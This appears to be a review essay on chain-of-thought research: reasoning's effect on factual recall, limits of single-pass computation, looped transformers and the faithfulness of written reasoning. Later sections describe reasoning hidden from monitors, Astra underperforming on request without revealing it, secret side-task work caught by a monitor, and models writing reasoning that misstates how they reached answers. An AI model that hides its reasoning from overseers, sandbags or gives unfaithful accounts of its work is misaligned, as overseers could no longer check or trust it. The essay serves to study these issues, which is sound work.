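*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how far reasoning extends what a model can retrieve, then tested which part of the reasoning helps. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let users switch reasoning on or off. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets: SimpleQA Verified, which has difficult factual questions that people might really ask, and EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

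The models answered each question 100 times in each mode. From these answers the researchers estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a question that a model gets right with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of a right answer on each attempt, is 1%, the model has a 63% chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts. If reasoning raises p to 2%, that chance rises to 87%. A high k, the number of attempts, therefore makes it easier to detect changes in the probability of answers that the model rarely gives.

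Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, some values nearly doubled. To compare models, the researchers combined the results for all values of k into one number, Ω:

Ω = Σ k × (pass@k on − pass@k off) / (pass@k off) ÷ Σ k

Each term is the relative improvement at one value of k, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%. Multiplying by k gives more weight to larger numbers of attempts, so when k runs from 1 to 100, the upper half of the range gets about three quarters of the weight. Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the models, and higher on SimpleQA Verified than on the easier EntityQuestions.

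The paper describes the additional answers as effectively unreachable without reasoning. That is fair in practice, but 100 failed attempts can't show whether an answer has no chance of appearing or a 1 in 1,000 chance.

With enough attempts, a model can also get right answers by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a mathematics test with only 30 different answers, on which a model got every question right at least once in 8,192 attempts. The question about Pennington's induction has a similar weakness, since only a few dozen years are plausible. A model that spread its guesses over more years would improve its pass@100 without remembering anything. Guessing an author or a spouse by chance is much harder. Reasoning also improved accuracy on a single attempt, which spreading the guesses would not do.

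Multi-step deduction does not seem to explain the gains either. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact. If reasoning helped mainly by breaking questions into parts, Ω should have been larger for the questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that it was, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the estimate for those questions was compatible with no benefit. But there were few such questions, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

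### Filler text in place of reasoning

If the model has nothing to deduce, the extra tokens might help just by letting the network compute more. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing each chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

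The filler contains no information about the question, but the network can build on the calculations it made at earlier tokens. (Filler also helps some models with mathematics.)

Gemini may also simply work better with reasoning on, perhaps because more of its training took place in that mode. The researchers therefore added a condition in which reasoning was on but "Let me think." appeared only once. Any advantage of the mode itself should show up in both filler conditions, but the long filler consistently did better. On the Pennington question, Gemini gave the correct year, 2018, with the long filler and a wrong year with the single sentence.

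Adding filler improved results on SimpleQA Verified up to about 2,048 tokens, but results then declined steadily as the researchers doubled the length to 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real reasoning on Ω. The difference was small on a single attempt, where real reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a later analysis that left out a few questions from each set. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more over many attempts, possibly because real chains of thought differ from one attempt to the next, while the filler always has the same words.

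### Related facts as prompts for memory

When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons about a simple question, it often lists related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra.

To find out whether such facts help by themselves, Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract them from each chain of thought. They removed anything already in the question and any statement that gave the correct answer or the answer the model had chosen. Then they gave Gemini the remaining list, either in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of the chain of thought with reasoning on. For comparison, they used meaningless text of about the same length.

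Recall was clearly better with the facts than with the meaningless text in both conditions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the chain of thought with a short list of facts worked as well as full reasoning. The researchers call this effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

A list of facts could still reveal the answer indirectly, so the researchers repeated the test with reasoning off and a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above that of the meaningless text. In the Nepal example, with reasoning off, Gemini named the tenth king when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given meaningless text of the same length. However, the list also removes the need to count, so the model only has to recall who came after the ninth king. Written steps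 can therefore help with more than recall, even when a question asks for a single fact.

The model can also prime itself with made-up facts. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in the chains of thought. On SimpleQA Verified, final answers were correct 41.4% of the time when all the stated facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

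Much of that difference may come from hard questions, which tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains that contained false facts and ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. But success rates based on as few as ten answers are noisy, and this noise flattens the slope even if false facts do no harm.

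Better evidence comes from a simulation that chose among the 100 responses to each question. On SimpleQA Verified, average accuracy was 30.2% when it chose at random from the responses that stated facts, and 31.3% when it chose only from those whose facts were all true. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 59.8%. So among responses to the same question, those with false facts were wrong more often, but the difference was modest. The researchers did not insert the false facts, so these may not have caused the wrong answers. An attempt that has already gone wrong may produce both.

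### Answers that the model almost never gives

Researchers can use a probe to check whether a model has stored an answer, even if the model doesn't produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

The study measures knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scores higher. The scores come from either the probe or the model's output probabilities. For the latter, the researchers tried both the probability of the answer itself and the probability that the model would call it true. The probe ranked the answers better than the best output score for every model, with a relative advantage that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for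 Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

One question was about which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model had never generated the correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

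Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, so a high rank for the correct answer is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact than if the model had produced the answer itself. The probe could also respond to wording. When Villuri and colleagues tested models on writing out the conclusions of arguments, they found that ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Short names offer fewer such clues. A skewed cut-off explained most of the YES-or-NO results from Villuri and colleagues, but it cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because moving a cut-off does not change the order of the answers.

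*Inside-Out* did not test reasoning, so we can't tell whether reasoning would recover the answers its probe found. But its evidence, which does not depend on any chain of thought, makes it more plausible that a model can store facts it can't recall.

### Recall, guessing or deduction?

These gains seem to come from better recall, not just from more varied answers that are more likely to include a right one. Calderon and colleagues checked this by counting how many of the eight answers to each question were correct. In models with a reasoning mode, reasoning increased both the share of questions with at least one right answer and the share with nearly all answers right. More variety alone could not produce the second increase.

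Prompting the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models for a chain of thought increased the first share and reduced the second. More variety may explain much of their improvement. Training in how to reason therefore seems to matter, although these models also differ from the others in size and training data.

Another model without a reasoning mode, OLMo 2, gained almost nothing from written steps. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LUMOS*. Its training text is public, so they could check which facts it had seen. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy on web facts from the training text fell from 70.1% to 66.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 80.2% to 78.9% for the 32-billion version. The questions were multiple choice, however, so the correct answer was already among the options and reasoning had less to retrieve.

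In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B answered 60.1% of TriviaQA trivia questions correctly with reasoning and 45.2% with an empty thinking section. They didn't test the model with filler text in place of reasoning, so part of the gap could be because the model usually reasons before answering and does worse in an unfamiliar format.

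When they trained the model further on trivia questions, rewarding only correct answers, accuracy with reasoning rose to 70.0%. The chains of thought did not become noticeably better, but the trained model often stated the right answer sooner. The researchers remark that it sometimes seemed to guess more accurately. On the more obscure questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. Better guessing could reasonably explain some of the TriviaQA improvement, since a model has more information to base a guess on when the trivia is popular.

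Deduction is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues argue for recall because reasoning recovers encoded facts much more often than non-encoded ones. They acknowledge that deduction would partly predict this too, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could deduce it. The filler experiment is stronger evidence, because "Let me think." contains no written deduction. The network could still combine facts internally, but for questions such as who wrote a particular book, the simpler explanation is that the model retrieved the name. For strong models with a reasoning mode, recall is probably the main explanation.

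That conclusion is about many facts together, and any single recovered answer could still be a guess. A researcher can test a single answer by switching reasoning off and placing the question after text in which the fact would normally appear, as in WikiProfile. A correct answer is then good evidence that the model has stored the fact, provided the text does not give the answer away. The researcher can also estimate how often reasoning produces right answers without memory by asking similar questions about events after the model's training data ended. In *LUMOS*, step-by-step prompting did not help the 7-billion-parameter model with such questions. On one set of recent news questions, its accuracy went from 33.9% to 31.7%, with 25% expected from guessing.

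## How much can a model work out without writing the steps?

Naming the author of a book takes one act of recall. Other questions take several operations, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. When a model answers such a question wrongly, it may have stored every fact it needs but been unable to complete the operations before its first token.

### What a written token adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, and the top layer produces the scores from which the model picks its next token. Developers fix the number of layers when they design a model (GPT-3 had 96), so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one.

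A single forward pass limits how long a chain of dependent operations can be, but it can run independent operations side by side. To check whether 91 is prime, a network could divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in the same few layers, because none of the divisions depends on the result of another. But when each instruction in a list rearranges the same row of five cups, the order after each instruction depends on the order after the previous one.

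If the model writes down the order after each instruction, the next forward pass can start from that order with all its layers still available.

Complexity theorists have proved a version of this. In one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Following the cups is outside this class unless TC0 is larger than most complexity theorists believe. So for any such transformer, some lists of instructions are too long to follow reliably in one pass. A transformer that writes out steps can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical computation, if the number of written tokens can grow as a fixed power of the question's length.

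The theorem doesn't predict where a particular model will fail, because it concerns questions that grow without limit and networks with ideal settings. The number of layers doesn't determine the longest chain a model can follow either, since a network could combine the rearrangements two at a time, reducing 64 of them to 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, in six rounds. We would need experiments to find out whether a model has learned to do anything like this.

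### Where steps helped older models

The early experiments fit this account fairly well. Sprague and colleagues found 110 papers from three 2024 conferences that compared step-by-step prompts with direct ones, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Step-by-step prompts raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. In all other categories together, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

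Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. They also tested planning a solution separately from carrying it out, and found that writing out steps helped mainly with carrying it out. A conventional solver given the model's plan did that part even better. Turning a word problem into equations may need only a familiar pattern, but solving the equations takes a chain of intermediate results.

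Each written step also gives the model another chance to make a mistake. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked several models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times. Step-by-step prompts raised the average score of most models without a reasoning mode, with the largest gain, 13.5%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. When a model can work out the answer in one forward pass, answering directly can be more reliable.

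### Direct ability in human minutes

To compare models across many kinds of question, Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty by the time a person would need. A model's time horizon without a chain of thought is the typical human time for tasks that the model gets right half the time when it answers directly. They published the work as the paper *Think Fast* in June 2026. It covers 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

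The researchers fit a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, s is how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is one half.

The human times are for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some come from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the others. As a second scale, the researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt.

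Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. This horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Earlier research had found that the horizon for software tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, so written steps made a growing difference to what models could do, even as their direct answers improved.

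Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, had already measured this time horizon for mathematics alone. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of successive models was doubling every nine months.

Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since a model that normally reasons first is rarely told to answer instantly. But memory could make the figures too high, because some of the benchmarks test factual recall, and a model may remember in one step what a person would have to work out.

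### GPT-6 Astra

At that rate, models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to have passed that already.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no reasoning setting below "low", so getting direct answers from Astra takes some care. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a run at that setting with an instruction to give the final answer as the first token. Astra followed the instruction almost perfectly, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. The run covered 37 of the 43 benchmarks and about 29,000 questions.

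| Direct answers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The two models had different instructions, and Astra answered each question once instead of eight times, but neither difference is likely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%. But the gains are very uneven. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake but failed most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles.

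This unevenness makes it hard to give Astra a single horizon. The ordinary fit puts it at 2.5 hours, but the curve is almost flat, with a steepness s of only 0.276. On this curve, Astra solves 80% of one-minute questions, 50% of those that take a person 2.5 hours and 35% of those that take 25 hours. A change of five percentage points in the success rate near the middle would roughly double or halve the horizon.

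Part of the problem is that Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few long questions that it could fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

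The result depends heavily on how many imaginary failed benchmarks are included. With three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes and the interval runs from 10 minutes to 5.1 hours. With only one, at 4 hours, the median is 1.2 hours and the interval's upper end is 219 hours.

Readers of the estimate asked what evidence supports the zeros. The researchers replied that direct success on a 32-hour task seems implausible, and that Astra does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions of them. This argument is reasonable for 32 hours but much less convincing for 2 hours, because Astra's results on the longest real questions show no sign of a sudden drop to zero. If Astra's success doesn't fall steadily as the time a task takes humans increases, it may have no well-defined horizon, though the evidence still suggests one above 8 minutes.

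Two other figures depend less on invented data. The horizon for 80% success is 60 seconds on the real benchmarks and 90 seconds with the imaginary ones added, so it changes far less than the 50% horizon, which the same assumption divides by eight. The other figure comes from competition mathematics, where Astra gets enough questions wrong for an ordinary fit to work. That benchmark alone gives a horizon of 15 or 24 minutes, depending on how the fit is summarised. In separate tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured 30.9 minutes on competition problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

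The time horizon in mathematics seems to have grown several times over from one model to the next. For other subjects, the scores in the table are more informative than a horizon in minutes.

### Filler tokens in mathematics

Meaningless text before the answer improved Gemini's recall of facts and also improves Astra's mathematics. In the benchmarks, a count from 1 to some number N followed each question, and the model still had to answer immediately.

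| Length of the count | Gain in competition mathematics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 9.5 points |
| 500 | 12.4 points |
| 1,000 | 11.6 points |

Without filler, Astra scored 77.1%, so a count to 500 removed more than half of its errors.

The count contains no working, and because it is part of the prompt, the network processes all of it in the same forward pass as the question. It gives each layer hundreds more positions at which to calculate something and pass it up to the next layer, but it adds no layers. A network could use these positions to try several approaches at once or to keep several partial results, but not to follow a chain of dependent steps longer than its layers allow.

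Filler therefore helps to show whether a model lacks room for parallel work or lacks depth. If filler closes much of the gap between direct and step-by-step answers, the model lacked room for parallel work, and the content of the written steps mattered less than it seemed. If filler does nothing and written steps still help, the model more likely lacked depth, although it may also never have learned to use filler for that kind of task. Gains elsewhere were smaller, at 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond with a count to 500. Filler can also lower scores. On a set of 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered Astra's score by 14.2 points.

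### Adding one fact at a time

Benchmarks measure how often a model fails, but not where. Researchers can test serial depth more directly by making the beginning of a question longer while keeping the end the same.

To answer one question, a model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra gave the right element every time, with no reasoning tokens. Longer versions of the question replace "Belgrade" with a description of the city, which the model has to identify first.

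| How the question identifies the city | Attempts per model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 20% | 0% |

The last steps are identical in all four versions, and Astra can do them. With 50 attempts per version, chance could explain the drop from 70% to 62%, but the other two drops are too large for that.

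The final row is the most informative. It adds only the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, which is surely one of the easiest in the chain for a model as strong as Astra, yet accuracy fell from 62% to 20%. A shortage of serial computation explains this drop much better than ignorance does. Even the 20% may overstate how often Astra worked out the answer. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that failed partway through the chain and guessed a likely length would sometimes name the right element.

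Difficulty depends on more than the number of links. In another question, the model must name a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. A longer version replaces "sake" with the national drink of a country identified only by its flag, and Astra still got all 20 right. Flags and national drinks are very familiar associations, and a network may retrieve several of those almost as easily as one.

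Over 24 such prompts, Astra's limit seems to be about four or five links when some facts are obscure, and Sol's two or three. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. But a person who knew the facts could answer most of them in under two minutes, well below any estimate of Astra's time horizon. Human time is a poor guide to serial depth, because a network can do some half-hour human tasks in parallel but must follow a chain of facts in sequence, even if the chain takes a person only a few seconds.

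Recalling a fact in the middle of a chain seems to be especially hard. Detkov and colleagues' models combined two facts every time when the prompt supplied them, but much less reliably when they had to recall both. This may be because a network stores particular facts in particular layers. If it works out "Ulm" only after passing the layer that holds the facts about Ulm, it can't return to that layer during the same forward pass.

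### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through some or all of the same layers again before producing a token. This technique is also called recurrent depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from 2026, runs through its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers with the stored weights of 22.

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the company had used looping in part of the model. The report alarmed safety researchers because calculations inside a loop leave no text for anyone to read (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). Many of them worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the method and taking it further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning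 would stay legible.

How much looping contributed to Astra's direct answers is still in dispute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That difference might seem too small to produce a horizon several times longer. Astra's control over what it writes in its chain of thought increased along with its ability to answer directly, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause the increase in control. More capable models also tend to need fewer written steps, whatever their architecture.

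But a factor of two could matter a great deal. A second pass through the layers would give the network another chance to look up a fact that it missed the first time, and the results it carries into that pass hold much more information than one written token. In tasks where a network can combine steps in pairs, going from 6 rounds to 12 raises the number of steps it can handle from 64 to 4,096. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works this way. The convincing test would be to train two models that differ only in looping and give both the Belgrade questions. In experiments on much smaller models, repeating layers improved multi-step mathematics and left the amount of stored knowledge almost unchanged, so it is at least plausible that looping contributes.

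### The same gap in different models

Suppose Sol and Astra both get the Belgrade question wrong when they answer directly and right when they write out the steps. The difference is unsurprising for Sol, which misses that question 70% of the time, probably because the chain is too long for it, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it knows whom the airport is named after. Astra normally handles the same chain without trouble, so a sudden failure would need another explanation, such as the influence of something in the prompt or concealment. A researcher therefore has to know how well each model usually does on unrelated questions with the same number of links.

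The researcher can also supply one intermediate result at a time, as the shorter versions of the question do. If the model answers correctly when "Einstein's birthplace" is replaced with "Ulm", and it can name the birthplace when asked for it alone, then it had both facts but lacked the depth to combine them. If the direct answer is still wrong when every intermediate result is supplied, too little computation did not cause the error.

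When direct and procedural answers agree, the model may still have taken the steps internally. Astra scores perfectly on chains of lookups without writing the steps, so writing them couldn't improve its score, but the network presumably still had to follow the links. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), which extracted reasoning that commercial providers keep hidden, found that even when Astra writes out its reasoning, it often skips routine calculations and simple derivations and carries on as if it had written them. Strong models that were given its chains of thought could use them almost fully, while weaker ones could use only part of them, perhaps because they couldn't fill in the missing steps.

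This leaves less to see for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check its behaviour. Ward and colleagues judged that even three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether a situation looks like a test. Astra can also underperform on request without revealing it in its written steps. There is still plenty that Astra can't do internally. OpenAI asked it to work secretly, during a programming task, on mathematics problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

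## Does the written procedure determine the answer?

Even when a model writes out every step, its answer may not depend on those steps. The model may compute an answer first and then write steps that lead to it, which is called post-hoc reasoning. It may also write steps that lead to one answer and then give a different one.

Agreement between a model's direct and step-by-step answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when the written reasoning is post-hoc. Suppose a model names 7 as the smallest prime factor of 91, both directly and after trial division. The step-by-step answer is a fairly independent check on the direct one if the model relied on the division. But if the model had already arrived at 7 and fitted the division to it, the step-by-step answer only repeats the direct one and doesn't help confirm it.

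The agreement alone doesn't show which of these happened. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a looser connection between agreement and post-hoc reasoning than researchers have often assumed. Models mostly kept their direct answer when they already leaned strongly towards one option, but their reasoning more often misrepresented how they reached their answer when they leaned only weakly. Researchers have to interfere with the steps to find out whether they affect the answer.

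### Cutting and corrupting the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. On three sets of school science questions, the full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

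The improvement in accuracy from writing out steps was a poor guide to how much the answers depended on them. On LogiQA, a logic test, the model scored 42% without steps and 43% with them, yet AQuA was the only test where its answers depended more on the steps. The steps must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the written steps and let the model continue. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. In that case the steps affected the answer.

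Negative results are harder to interpret. If a model keeps its answer after someone inserts a mistake, it may not have used the steps, or it may have detected the mistake. If it keeps its answer after someone deletes the steps, it didn't need them, but it may still have used them when they were there. Deleting the steps can also reduce the computation a newer model can do before answering. Lanham and colleagues' model gained nothing when dots replaced its reasoning, but filler text helps Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. For such models, it is fairer to replace the steps with filler of the same length than to delete them.

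### An answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the cutting test to models with a reasoning mode. They first had the model answer directly, before any reasoning. Then, after each sentence of reasoning, they closed the thinking section and made the model answer at once. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once.

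| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 41% | 32% | 44% |
| Problems with numeric answers | 81% | 69% | 90% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 40% | 25% |
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 1% | 13% |

In the paper's headline figure, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions. That average depends on the mix of tasks (the unweighted average of the four figures in the table is 43%) and describes none of them well. Qwen3-4B's reasoning almost never affects which tool it chooses, but when it solves a numeric problem, it rarely keeps its direct answer from start to finish.

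Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after it last changed its answer. Datta and colleagues suggest that such text may explain a decision already made, but some of it could be checking. Adding up a column of figures a second time is useful even if the total is the same, because it could have exposed a mistake. The checks can't have exposed many mistakes, though, because using a probe to decide when to stop the reasoning saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

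The forced answers are also unstable. On numeric problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences 3.4 times per problem. A single forced answer partway through is therefore weak evidence of what the model had settled on.

### Reading the answer before the steps begin

Researchers can use a probe to look for an early answer without changing the text. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.

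The researchers recorded each network's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged these separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and took the difference as a direction, w:

w = mean activation before "yes" − mean activation before "no"

The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations line up with w. Given one question that the model will answer yes and one that it will answer no, a useless probe would rank them correctly half the time. On anachronisms and questions about social behaviour, the probes ranked such pairs correctly at least 98% of the time for every model. On logical deduction, the figure was only 69% to 88%. A probe can't detect an answer that the model still has to work out, and written steps can matter a great deal on this task, where they raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

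However, an answer that a probe can read early isn't necessarily final. Before Qwen 2.5 7B started writing its reasoning, a probe could predict its answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 6% of those answers. But when Cox and colleagues edited the reasoning to imply the opposite answer, the model changed its answer 78% of the time.

To test whether the direction w influences the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing:

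new activation = old activation + α × w

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. This reversed a correct answer in more than half of the cases, and it worked better than pushing equally hard in a random direction. The written reasoning then contained errors. One model, pushed towards no, wrote again that limes were the cheapest fruit but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Another was asked whether Ada had won a golf tournament in which Mel finished above her. Pushed towards yes, it put Ada above Mel and answered that she had won.

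The steering continued at every token, through the reasoning and the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning, even though the golf example looks like a model inventing support for a conclusion it already has. Much of the steered reasoning was also faulty. In a random sample of 200 cases, a second model judged that 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

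The evidence is weaker for models trained to reason. On GPT-OSS-20B, probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that these models' answers depend more on the written steps, which would make sense if training rewards steps that lead to correct answers. Alternatively, their steering method may not work well on this model.

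### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-documented mismatch between the procedure a model describes and the one it uses involves simple addition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, built from features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how these features influenced one another to produce the answer.

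Two routes run in parallel. One works with approximate sizes, so that features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The first route is too imprecise to distinguish 92 from 95, but the second narrows the answer to numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105. Of these, 95 is the closest to 92.

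When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the trace showed no sign that the model had used it. The researchers repeated the trace with the longer conversation and found the same features.

A model can misdescribe how it adds without any deception. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain addition, and it learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. Nothing in that training forces the explanation to match the computation. A model's account of how it reached a direct answer is mostly evidence of how people usually describe such a calculation.

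The example is limited evidence about chains of thought because the explanation came after the answer and so could not have affected it. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used that line. The method also gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captures a small part of what the network does. The researchers did test the last-digit feature in a different setting. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

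In another case, the answer seems to have shaped the steps even though the steps came first. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate. Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it. For an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal features matched the written steps. A reader who saw only the text would have no obvious way to tell these cases apart.

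### Reversed comparison questions

Tracing features takes hours per prompt and requires access to the network. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used a test that needs only the model's replies. They asked a model to reason step by step about whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. They chose questions where exactly one answer is yes, so a model that answers no to both has contradicted itself.

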